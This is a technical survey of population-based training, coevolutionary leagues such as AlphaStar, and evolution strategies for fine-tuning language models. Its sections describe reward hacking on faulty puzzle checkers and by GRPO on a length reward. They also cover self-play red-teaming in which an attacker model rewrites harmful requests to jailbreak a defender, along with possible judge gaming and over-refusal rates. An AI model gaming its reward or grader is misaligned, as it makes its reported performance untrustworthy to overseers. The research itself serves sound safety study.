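Jaderberg and colleagues drew the family trees of their Atari and image-generation runs and found that, in each, every final network descended from a single initial one. Several lineages survived for a long time before one took over. But the final networks were all versions of one solution, and they could all share any weakness in their ancestor's weights.

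Doulazmi and colleagues separated this effect from the choice of settings by giving all 32 agents the same fixed settings and allowing only the copying of weights. On two robots, this beat 32 independent runs because agents that had been lucky in their exploration passed on what they had learned. Elsewhere it did worse than independent runs, which they attribute to diversity collapse. Some of the gain from population based training therefore comes from copying lucky agents rather than finding better settings, and the same copying can leave the population stuck.

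### Capture the Flag and evolved rewards

In the experiments so far, selection changed how a network trained but mostly left its reward unchanged. DeepMind's Capture the Flag experiment, published in *Science* in 2019, also applied selection to the agents' rewards. An earlier version of the paper, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018), describes the experiment.

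In capture the flag, two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. A player tagged by an opponent drops the flag and is sent back to base. A match lasts five minutes, or 4,500 actions per agent. An agent rewarded only for the final result learned nothing, because the reward did not show which of its actions had mattered.

The researchers therefore gave each of 30 agents an internal reward made up of 13 numbers. Each number was the reward or penalty for one kind of event, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or letting the other team score. Training worked at two levels.

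- Gradient training changed an agent's weights to increase its total internal reward.
- Selection compared agents by their estimated chance of winning. A weaker agent copied a stronger one's weights, settings and internal rewards, and each copied number had a 5% chance of changing by 20% up or down.

Suppose an agent gets a large reward for picking up the flag and very little for bringing it home. It may learn to grab the flag and soon lose it. Its internal reward would be high, but it would lose matches, so selection would tend to replace both the agent and its rewards.

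The evolved rewards changed over 450,000 training games. The reward for picking up the enemy flag was large early on but later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for losing a flag both doubled. Agents also defended their home base more often towards the end.

One comparison isolates the effect of evolving the rewards. Two sets of agents used the same kind of network and the same population method, but one learned from the game's standard points and the other evolved its own rewards. In a version of the game without opponents, which neither set had trained on, pairs of agents captured 14 flags per match with the standard points and 23 with evolved rewards. The full system, which also had a memory that works at two speeds, captured 37.

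In a tournament with 40 human players, pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of people. The agents reacted faster and aimed better, but they still won more often than people when the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to a human level. After six hours of practice on one fixed map, two professional game testers learned the agents' preferred routes and won consistently by avoiding them, but they won only 25% of the time when the map changed every game.

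Evolution could adjust only the sizes of the rewards. The designers chose the 13 events and decided whether each was good or bad, and changes of 20% can't turn a reward into a penalty. Agents were selected for winning throughout, but their opponents came from the same changing population, which makes this a case of coevolution, like the larger leagues that DeepMind later built for StarCraft. Jaderberg and colleagues name greedy selection and the difficulty of keeping the population diverse as limitations.

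### Recent versions and language models

Newer variants replace the random changes with a statistical model that predicts which settings will help, but users must still choose how often to select. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, report that no earlier variant consistently beats the others, and that results depend heavily on the interval between selections. Their version starts with short intervals. When progress stalls, it restarts with a longer one, keeping part of what the networks have learned and adding noise to it. On eight image-classification and robot-control tasks, with a budget of eight full training runs, it matched or beat five earlier variants on average. It also matched or beat random search and two tuning methods that stop unpromising runs early.

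Population based training has had little use in the later stages of language model training. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) tested it there in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, using reinforcement learning to train models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on automatically graded tasks such as puzzles, mathematics and office chores. Each population had eight models, and each model ran on four Nvidia B200 chips. Most experiments took 2,112 chip-hours per method, and one took 2,880.

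Copying too often would make the models alike, so a model copies another only if it is in the bottom quarter and well behind the best. If the gap is smaller, the program changes only the model's settings. Because some settings make training slower, the program compares models after equal running time rather than equal numbers of steps.

The table gives two test scores for each method, in per cent. One is the average across all eight models. The other is the score of the model that did best on a separate validation set, which is the model an engineer would normally keep.

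| Task | Eight independent runs (average / chosen) | Independent runs with varied settings | Population method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron (mixed reasoning) | 49.3 / 56.8 | 45.9 / 60.0 | 60.6 / 62.0 |
| Enigmata (puzzles) | 75.4 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 77.4 | 77.6 / 78.1 |
| AppWorld, normal (using apps) | 77.0 / 78.5 | 75.6 / 72.8 | 84.7 / 86.9 |
| AppWorld, harder | 56.8 / 68.4 | 52.7 / 51.1 | 63.2 / 64.2 |
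| Enigmata, poor starting settings | 40.9 / 45.9 | – | 76.4 / 76.7 |

The population method had the higher average in every comparison, partly because copying replaces the weakest models. When only the chosen models are compared, it was well ahead on the normal AppWorld tasks, level on Enigmata with tuned settings, and behind the independent runs on the harder AppWorld tasks. On Nemotron, the chosen model from a repeat of the whole experiment scored 60.1, about the same as the best of the runs with varied settings.

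The benefit was clearest when the starting settings were poor. The independent models improved at first and then got much worse, while the population kept improving. Copying alone brought the chosen model to 70.5, and changing the settings as well added about six more points. The program can also copy from earlier saved versions if they score at least as well as the current best, which probably helped it recover from failed training.

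Eight independent runs may therefore do about as well as population based training for a team that has already tuned its settings. The method is more useful on an unfamiliar task, where it can spare the team a series of failed attempts.

Xu and colleagues also had to repair the Enigmata puzzles before using them. In one family of sliding puzzles, a model could earn about half the marks by always answering that there was no solution. The checker for two arithmetic games accepted answers that used forbidden operations. Validation used the same kind of checker as training, so selection would have favoured a model that exploited these faults and would have copied its weights to the other models.

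## The StarCraft league and the problem of strategies that cycle

An agent that learns rock, paper, scissors by playing against itself can keep beating its previous version without getting any better at the game. If each version always plays a single move, and the next version learns the move that beats it, the agent cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

| Round | Latest version | New version | Against the latest version | Against the one before it |
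|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | Wins | – |
| 2 | Paper | Scissors | Wins | Loses to rock |
| 3 | Scissors | Rock | Wins | Loses to paper |
| 4 | Rock | Paper | Wins | Loses to scissors |

By round 3 the agent is playing rock again, even though its training record contains only wins. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, call the cause "intransitive superiority", in which A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A.

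One remedy is to keep all the past versions and train against each of them equally often. With rock and paper in the pool, paper wins one game and draws the other, while scissors wins one and loses one, so the next version stays with paper. Later versions still switch moves, but the pool approaches a third of each. No move wins more often than it loses against that mixture, so when both players use it, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. In more complex games, the pool also keeps the agent from forgetting how to beat its earlier opponents.

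### The league

In the video game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Neither can see most of what the other is doing, and an army that defeats one plan may lose to another. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play the game by having a league of agents play each other.

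Every agent started as a network trained on 971,000 recorded games to imitate human players. It then learned from its own wins and losses by gradient-based reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. From time to time the program saved a frozen copy of an agent as a new player in the league, which had almost 900 players by the end. The 12 agents in training were of three kinds.

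- **Main agents.** These three, one for each of the game's races, were the ones DeepMind wanted to be strong. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players of every kind. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and old main agents that they could no longer beat.
- **Main exploiters.** These three played only against main agents, to find their weaknesses. When one of them beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the program saved a copy and reset it to the imitation network.
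- **League exploiters.** These six played against all past players, looking for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. After saving a copy, the program reset them with a probability of 25%.

An exploiter can be useful without being a good all-round player. If it finds a trick that works only against the current main agents, they have to learn to counter it. In population based training, networks copy the weights of stronger networks, but agents in the league never do this. The league selects their opponents, and gradient training updates their weights.

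### Choosing opponents

Games against old players can waste time because the agent may win nearly all of them. The league therefore picks a past player with probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's win rate against that player and p sets how strongly the rule favours difficult opponents. The table uses p = 2 and also shows the league's alternative rule, x(1 − x).

| Win rate against the player | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
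|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

If only the first two players were available, the squared rule would give 98% of the games to the one the agent beats 30% of the time. A player that always loses to the agent would get no games.

The rule also changes what the agent learns. Suppose it beats 99 players 90% of the time and always loses to one other. Its average win rate is 89%, and choosing opponents at random would give the difficult player only 1% of the games. Under the squared rule, the 99 players have a combined weight of 0.99 and the difficult one has a weight of 1, so the difficult player gets about half the games. The agent then has to improve against that player instead of relying on a good average.

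An agent can learn as little from an opponent that is far too strong as from one that is far too weak. The second rule therefore gives the most weight to evenly matched opponents. Vinyals and colleagues used it for the main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling.

### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in a smaller setting, with one map and one race. They rated agents by Elo, a score calculated from wins and losses, and also measured how hard each league was to exploit as a whole.

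| League | Elo of main agents | Performance of whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

The next comparison used only main agents and varied how their opponents were chosen. The last column gives an agent's lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Worst win rate against a past version |
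|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, by the priority rule | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half priority rule | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents that played only the latest version became strong quickly but forgot more. Those that played only past versions remembered more but were much weaker after the same amount of training. Mixing the two kinds of opponent produced agents that did well on both measures, although their Elo was only 21 points higher than with plain self-play. Adding the exploiters raised Elo by another 284 points but required training more agents.

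Human games mattered more than any of this. Without them, the rating fell to 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" computer player. This test also used only main agents, so exploiters might have made up some of the difference. Still, the result suggests that competition mostly refined and combined what the agents had learned from people, and that they did not discover the basic strategies of StarCraft through competition alone.

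The full league contained many cycles. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors triples in which each agent beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3,000,000 that included an exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so they were not just cycling through the same strategies.

In 2019, AlphaStar played on the game's official online service and placed above 99.8% of ranked human players, reaching Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. A version trained only by imitation had placed above 84%. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes it as the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport without restrictions on the game. But AlphaStar played anonymously, so its opponents had little chance to study it. The ranking therefore doesn't show how it would have done against someone who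 could practise against it, as the professional testers did in Capture the Flag.

### Three ways for an arms race to fail

Besides cycling, coevolution can fail because the two sides settle into mediocrity (mediocre stability) or become too unequal to learn from each other (disengagement). In *Caring versus Sharing*, Cartlidge and Bullock reproduced all three failures with two populations of 100-bit strings, which they call hosts and parasites.

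Cycling appeared in a matching game between hosts and parasites, both represented by strings of ones and zeros. Each contest involves either the positions where the parasite has ones or those where it has zeros, and a parasite with more ones is more likely to play the ones. The host wins if it matches the parasite in at least 30 of those positions. Hosts may first collect ones to win the contests over ones. The parasites respond by collecting zeros, so the hosts switch to zeros, and the parasites then return to ones. A host with a balanced string would be a better generalist, but selection keeps favouring whatever beats the current parasites.

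Cartlidge and Bullock saw mediocre stability when they added a standard method for keeping a population diverse. Hosts that beat the same parasite now shared one point, so a host earned more for beating parasites that few others could beat. The cycling stopped, but the hosts split into two groups, one specialising in ones and the other in zeros. The parasites settled at about half ones and half zeros. Hosts won roughly half their contests, but each was nearly helpless in one version of the game.

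To study disengagement, they used an even simpler contest, in which the string with more ones wins. They gave parasites an advantage by making 75% of their mutations produce ones, compared with 50% for hosts. Once every parasite beats every host, all the parasites have the same score and so do all the hosts. Selection then can't favour any individual over others in its population, and mutation pushes the parasites back towards 75 ones and the hosts back towards 50. In one run, the populations stayed disengaged from generation 250 to generation 500.

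Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy was to stop rewarding parasites for winning everything. If x is a parasite's number of wins as a fraction of the best parasite's, its fitness is

f = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

With λ = 0.75, a parasite that wins three-quarters as often as the best one gets the highest fitness, 1, while the best one gets 0.89. When Cartlidge and Bullock repeated the run with the same random numbers and made this change at generation 250, the long disengagement did not occur, and both populations evolved more ones than they would have alone. In the matching game, a stronger version of the change, with λ = 0.5, led to generalist hosts. However, hosts face weaker opponents, so progress can stall if λ is too low. The best value changes during a run, and Cartlidge and Bullock had no automatic way to adjust it.

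POET's limits on difficulty and the league's x(1 − x) rule address the same problem by choosing contests that the learner sometimes wins and sometimes loses.

### Measuring progress when every opponent changes

A win rate against current opponents can stay at 50% while both sides improve, get worse or cycle through the same strategies. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) therefore distinguishes three kinds of progress.

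- Local progress is improvement against current opponents.
- Historical progress is improvement against opponents from earlier generations.
- Global progress is improvement against all possible opponents.

The rock, paper, scissors agent makes local progress in every round but no historical progress. Researchers can detect this by saving past opponents and playing the latest agent against each of them. They can't test an agent against every possible opponent, but they can estimate global progress by playing it against unfamiliar opponents from separate runs. They can also play it against opponents from later generations of the same run. If the agent already beats them, these later opponents may have lost an ability their ancestors had.

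The paper compares four training methods on simulated predator and prey robots, a task where earlier experiments had often ended in cycles. Each method had a budget of 75 billion simulation steps. The simplest saved the best robot of every generation and tested new robots against ten drawn at random from this archive. Another method, called Generalist, kept no archive. It trained robots against some of the current opponents and used the others to check that improvements weren't specific to the training opponents. All four methods made global progress in the long run, but Generalist made the most, even though its extra checks counted towards the budget.

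### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from MIT and Sakana AI, studied an arms race between programs written by a language model. The programs compete in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more programs, called warriors, share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing one instruction. They can copy themselves or overwrite each other's code, and the last one running wins.

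The method works in rounds.

1. Start with one warrior.
2. Evolve a new warrior to do well in a battle with all the earlier champions. GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model, edits the code, and MAP-Elites stores the best warriors of different kinds. Its two descriptors are how much memory a warrior uses and how many parallel processes it starts.
3. Freeze the best warrior as the new champion, and return to step 2.

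A warrior's fitness depends on how long it survives and how few others survive with it. In a battle between two warriors, they share two points spread evenly over the available time. If one dies halfway through and the other survives to the end, the one that dies gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5.

As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 warriors written by people. For 96.3% of these opponents, at least one evolved warrior won or drew. But the average evolved warrior beat or drew with only 27.9% of them, so most were specialists.

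Kumar and colleagues then ran the method for many rounds from each of 96 starting warriors and tested the champions on 317 human warriors not used in training. The champions' average generality, meaning the proportion of these warriors that a champion beat or drew with, rose over the rounds. One of the strongest champions reached 84.5%, but the researchers chose it as an example and it is not typical. The changing opponents may not explain all of the improvement, because later champions also benefited from more search. Each round could start from all the previous champions, and the researchers did not run an equally long search against one fixed opponent.

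In Core War, when each new warrior faced all the past champions, up to ten, instead of only the latest, the number of rock-paper-scissors triples fell by 77%. Warriors still became more general when they faced only the latest champion. Strategies can cycle, but some skills work against many opponents, and a lineage can acquire these while it cycles. Replacing the MAP-Elites grid, which maintained diversity within each round, with a single cell led to weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

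### Separate runs that became alike

The 96 runs started from different warriors and never interacted, yet their champions grew more alike in behaviour. Kumar and colleagues measured a warrior's behaviour by its results against each of the human warriors, and these results varied less from run to run as the rounds went on. The warriors' code, which they compared using a model that turns text into numbers, stayed as varied as before. They liken this to convergent evolution, in which separate species evolve similar features, such as eyes, by different genetic routes. The convergence in behaviour was weak, did not appear in every run, and became clear only when they combined many runs.

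Competition may not be the only cause of cycling. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had language models edit small programs 300 times in a row and kept every valid result, so there was no selection. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the edits returned to a program structure that had appeared before. Traditional random edits did not converge like this. A language model's tendency to repeat structures can therefore narrow a search before selection begins.

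This does not fully explain the Core War result, where behaviour converged but code did not. Repeating the experiment with random edits would help separate the two causes, but most random changes to a warrior produce a program that doesn't work.

### Safety training against a learning attacker

To teach language models to refuse harmful requests, developers usually train them on a fixed set of attacks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer. Liu, Jiang and colleagues compared this with training against an attacker that learns alongside the model, in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025).

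In their method, one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers the new version. A separate judge model decides whether the answer is harmful and whether the defender refused. The attacker gains if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model. The first four columns show the percentage of attacks that succeeded on benchmarks separate from the training prompts. The last column shows the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered. Both kinds of training also included examples of ordinary helpful answers.

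| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 16.9 | 74.2 | 21.7 | 13.1 | 99.2 |
| Fixed attacks | 12.2 | 50.5 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 98.8 |
| Learning attacker | 8.0 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 96.9 |

The model trained against the learning attacker was safer than the one trained against fixed attacks on three of the four benchmarks and about as safe on the fourth. It also refused slightly more harmless requests. Liu and colleagues report an average further improvement of 17% over fixed attacks across all the safety benchmarks. The model trained against fixed attacks had scored almost perfectly during training, so its training score was a poor guide to how it would handle new attacks.

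They also tried three automated attackers that adapt to the model's answers. These succeeded against the original 14-billion-parameter model in 76%, 22% and 17% of cases, and against the model trained with a learning attacker in 66%, 11% and 11%. This test did not include the model trained on fixed attacks, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the attacker's learning.

Freezing the defender harmed the attacker in turn by collapsing the diversity of its tactics. An attacker trained against an unchanging defender used a single tactic for 86% of its attacks. When the defender also learned, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, because a tactic stopped working once the defender could counter it.

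Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender would give a safe answer to every prompt. If some prompt produced a harmful answer, the attacker would use it, and the defender could do better by refusing. The result depends on training reaching an equilibrium, which is difficult in practice. "Safe" also means safe according to the judge, so a faulty judge could lead to evaluator gaming. The researchers checked for this gaming by training with one judge and testing with another, and most safety scores still improved.

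### The cost of a moving standard

Learning alongside an attacker took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks, because the model had to write new attacks and learn from 50% more samples. When both methods included the examples of helpful answers, each took roughly three and a half hours on a model with 8 billion parameters.

AlphaStar's opponents took far more computation to train. The 12 agents each trained on 32 of Google's TPU processors for 44 days, which adds up to about 16,900 processor-days. Nine of the 12 were exploiters, so three-quarters of this computation went into agents whose only purpose was to improve the other three. It remains unclear how good the main agents would have become without the exploiters if they had been given four times the computation.

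Testing also takes more computation when no single score is enough. To measure the generality of one warrior, Kumar and colleagues ran it against 317 opponents with 20 random starting positions each, a total of 6,340 battles. A simple statistical model that predicted generality from the code alone accounted for 46% of the variation. That might be enough to discard weak candidates early, but not to replace the battles.

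The extra computation is easiest to justify when the opponents are unknown or will adapt, as with people who play StarCraft or try to misuse a language model. Someone who only has to beat one known Core War program can use a single round of optimisation against it.

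## Evolution strategies and gradient training on the same task

Evolution strategies keep the objective fixed and change only the search method, whereas league training changes the opponents that a player has to beat. Researchers can therefore compare evolution strategies directly with gradient training. The method makes copies of a network, adds random noise to all the weights of each copy, scores the copies, and moves the original weights towards the noise that scored well.

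### Estimating a slope from scores

One round works as follows.

1. Make N copies of the network and add different random noise to the weights of each. The noise scale, σ, sets the size of the noise.
2. Score every copy.
3. Multiply each copy's noise by its score, average the results and divide by σ.
4. Move the original weights a small step in that direction and discard the copies.

If F is the score, x the weights and ε₁ to ε_N the noise, step 3 computes

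estimate = [F(x + σε₁)ε₁ + … + F(x + σε_N)ε_N] / (Nσ)

For example, take a single weight, x = 1, with the score F(x) = −x², a noise scale of 0.1, and two copies with noise of +1 and −1.

| Noise | Copy's weight | Score | Score × noise / 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 | −1.21 | −12.1 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −0.81 | 8.1 |

The average of −12.1 and 8.1 is −2, which is exactly the gradient of −x² at x = 1. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves from 1 to 0.8 and the score rises from −1 to −0.64.

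Either copy alone would have given a poor estimate. Subtracting the average score, −1.01, from both scores fixes this, because each row then gives −2. The versions for language models do this and also divide by the spread of the scores. They usually draw the noise from a normal distribution, so the estimate is right only on average.

Evolution strategies estimate the slope of the average score of noisy copies of x, not the slope of the score at x. They therefore favour weights for which nearby weights also score well.

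### Too many weights to search

The main objection to using evolution strategies on large models was that their errors grow with the number of weights. Suppose a network has d weights, but only the first affects the score, with a slope of 1. A pair of copies with opposite noise gives the correct slope for the first weight, but gives every other weight a slope of +1 or −1 at random, when the true slope is 0. Averaging over N pairs reduces the total squared error to (d − 1)/N. With 30 pairs and a billion weights, that is about 33 million, compared with a squared length of 1 for the true gradient.

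In this example, the errors fall on weights that do not affect the score. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) argued similarly in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* that feeding a simple model every input twice, and doubling the number of weights to match, does not make the problem harder. The difficulty depends on how many directions of change in the weights affect the result.

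Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI tested evolution strategies on small networks. On six simulated robot tasks, the method matched the final performance of TRPO, a gradient-based method, using between 0.3 and 7.9 times as much simulated experience. It did better than A3C, another gradient-based method, on 23 of 51 Atari games and worse on the other 28. Evolution strategies used about the same amount of computation as A3C but needed about three times as many frames of play.

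The method also ran well on many machines. If the machines share their random seeds, each can reconstruct the others' noise, so they only have to exchange scores. Training a humanoid robot to walk took about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. Salimans and colleagues expected an advantage on long tasks too. Reinforcement learning usually explores by choosing each action partly at random, so the noise in its gradient grows with the number of actions. Evolution strategies draw their random noise once for the whole attempt, so their gradient noise does not grow in this way.

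### Thirty copies of a language model

Earlier projects had used populations in the thousands for networks with at most a few million weights. Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies per round for language models with up to 8 billion weights. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines a few given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 100, 50, 6 and 3 and the target is 950, a solution is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

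The experiment compared evolution strategies with two gradient-based methods, PPO and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and gradient steps make the words in the better answers more likely. All the methods used the same number of training questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent and, for GRPO, shows the better of two settings.

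| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies won every comparison with a single group of settings, while the researchers tuned the other methods separately for each model.

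Later results suggest that the GRPO baseline was weak. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same evolution strategies code with a different implementation of GRPO. On Countdown, the 1B Llama model scored 15.2% with evolution strategies, close to the earlier 16.8%. With GRPO it scored 37.6%, compared with 14.5% in the earlier work. GRPO scored higher in seven of their eight comparisons, mostly by three or four points. The two groups may also have measured accuracy differently.

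The group that reported the original result then used this second implementation too. In *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) report that the two methods reached similar accuracy on Countdown with the 3B Qwen model. The first paper had found 60.5% for evolution strategies and 32.5% for reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues are also more cautious in the abstract of their conference version, where they write that the method outperforms "established RL implementations".

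An independent comparison was more favourable to evolution strategies. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading. After 300 rounds, evolution strategies scored 1.5 to 5.2 points higher than GRPO on all four. Together, these results show that evolution strategies can compete with GRPO on accuracy, but not that they are generally better.

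### Why 30 copies can be enough

A language model has already learned most of what it needs before fine-tuning. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning along a small number of directions in weight space can work as well as changing every weight. *Neural Thickets* (2026) applies a similar idea to random search. If a few directions account for most of the improvement, and many different weight changes move the model along them, random noise has a good chance of including a useful change.

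This could also explain why larger models seem to need fewer copies than smaller ones. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After 300 rounds, the training reward was lower with 16 copies than with 64 by 0.035 for the 0.5B model, but by only 0.005 for the 1.5B model and 0.003 for the 3B model.

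The population size needed also depends on the type of score. Cho and Han's *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* points out that fine-tuning can work with a population of one when the score measures how much probability the model gives to the correct text, but often needs about 30 with right-or-wrong scores. Two copies of the model that get the same questions right receive the same right-or-wrong score, so comparing them provides no information, while a finer score would usually separate them.

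### Forgetting earlier skills

The errors on weights that don't affect the score can still do harm, because those weights may matter for something else. Abdi and colleagues trained a 1.5B Qwen model on Countdown with evolution strategies and tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, eventually to about 10% below its peak, while with GRPO it stayed stable. Evolution strategies also moved the weights about a thousand times further than GRPO did, and Abdi and colleagues attributed the forgetting to this.

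Hoy and colleagues explain the distance as a random walk. Weights that don't affect the score receive a random push in every round, and the pushes add up. After T rounds with step size α, the expected squared distance from the starting point is

α² × T × d / N

where d is again the number of weights and N the number of copies. In their experiment, α was 0.00075, N was 30 and d was about 4 billion. The formula gives a distance of about 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0, compared with 1.0 and 1.8 for GRPO. Almost all of the movement is therefore what chance alone would produce.

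Training the model on four tasks in a row with evolution strategies lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while training with GRPO raised it to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, the model's score rose by 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 with GRPO.

The formula also suggests using more copies as a remedy. Schweighofer and colleagues tested this on Countdown, along with anchored weight decay, which needs less compute and pulls every weight slightly back towards its original value after each round. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

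| Method | Countdown | HellaSwag | Average of six earlier skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 copies | +45.3 | −8.2 | −5.2 |
| 128 copies | +48.6 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| 256 copies | +48.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| 30 copies, anchored | +43.8 | −0.7 | −1.0 |

Using 128 copies instead of 30 requires more than four times as many tests per round, while anchoring adds only 1% to 2% to the running time. The losses with 30 copies varied widely between runs. In one run, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over the first 300 rounds and later recovered completely, so Schweighofer and colleagues prefer to call the effect drift. When they trained a model with GRPO on a set of logic problems, it also lost earlier skills.

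These results suggest that the distance the weights moved does not explain the loss on its own. With 256 copies, the weights still moved more than ten times as far as under GRPO, but the average loss disappeared. Ba and colleagues suggest instead that Abdi and colleagues' model had overfitted its small training set. That may have contributed, but Schweighofer and colleagues also trained on only 200 examples, and more copies were enough to prevent most of the loss.

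*RL's Razor*, a workshop paper, offers another explanation for forgetting. It compares reinforcement learning with training on example answers, and finds that forgetting depends on how far the model's output probabilities shift on the new task. This rule does not seem to extend to evolution strategies. With 30 copies, evolution strategies shifted the outputs on Countdown much less than GRPO did, yet the model forgot more. The random drift appeared mainly on other tasks, so a test on Countdown would miss it.

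All these studies measured skills such as mathematics and general knowledge. Schweighofer and colleagues leave open whether a model's safety training survives the drift and whether anchoring would protect it.

### One answer or thirty-two

Two methods with the same target can produce models that differ in other ways. Ba and colleagues gave evolution strategies and GRPO the same amount of computation and measured how often a single answer was correct and how often at least one of 32 answers was. They trained the first three models in the table on GSM8K and averaged the results over six tests. They trained the last model on harder mathematics and averaged the results over four mathematics tests. All figures are percentages.

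| Model | One answer: before / GRPO / ES | 32 answers: before / GRPO / ES |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.0 / 42.9 / 41.5 | 80.2 / 79.9 / 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.1 / 47.1 / 45.9 | 78.6 / 77.0 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.1 / 61.0 / 59.6 | 83.0 / 81.5 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 1.5B | 47.7 / 52.9 / 49.9 | 77.4 / 78.0 / 78.9 |

GRPO did better when the model had one attempt and evolution strategies did better when it had 32, though some of the differences are small. On the 7B model, evolution strategies slightly reduced single-attempt accuracy. GRPO tends to concentrate the model on a few successful ways of answering (a form of diversity collapse), so its 32 attempts are more likely to repeat the same mistake.

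Ba and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety among the noisy copies. Suppose one copy solves a problem 90% of the time and another 10%. One answer from each gives a 91% chance that at least one is correct, while two answers from a model that is right half the time give only 75%. The finished model is a single network, so this helps only if the update preserves some of the variety. Ba and colleagues prove that the update can do so under certain conditions, but they do not show that every training run meets those conditions.

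The result for 32 answers may matter more to someone who can check answers automatically, such as by running a program's tests. GRPO would be better for a user who reads only one answer.

### Whether evolution strategies game their reward less

Qiu and colleagues also claim that evolution strategies are less prone to evaluator gaming. Their evidence comes from training a 7B Qwen model to answer briefly. The reward depended only on the difference in length between the model's answer and a short correct one, so if the correct answer was "Red", any three characters would earn the full reward.

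In the two settings where the penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs was zero or small, GRPO sometimes gamed the reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols. With larger penalties, the gaming stopped and GRPO's average reward reached 0.911. Evolution strategies reached 0.919 with no such penalty and showed no gaming.

Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons why evolution strategies might game the reward less than GRPO. First, GRPO picks words partly at random, so it can produce a high-reward symbol by chance and then reinforce it, while their version of evolution strategies always uses the most likely word from each noisy copy of the model. Second, evolution strategies favour weights whose noisy copies also score well. Suppose one set of weights scores 10 by gaming the test but its copies all score 0, while another set scores 8 without gaming it and so do its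 copies. Evolution strategies would favour the second set because its copies average 8, whereas a method that uses only the score of the original weights would favour the first.

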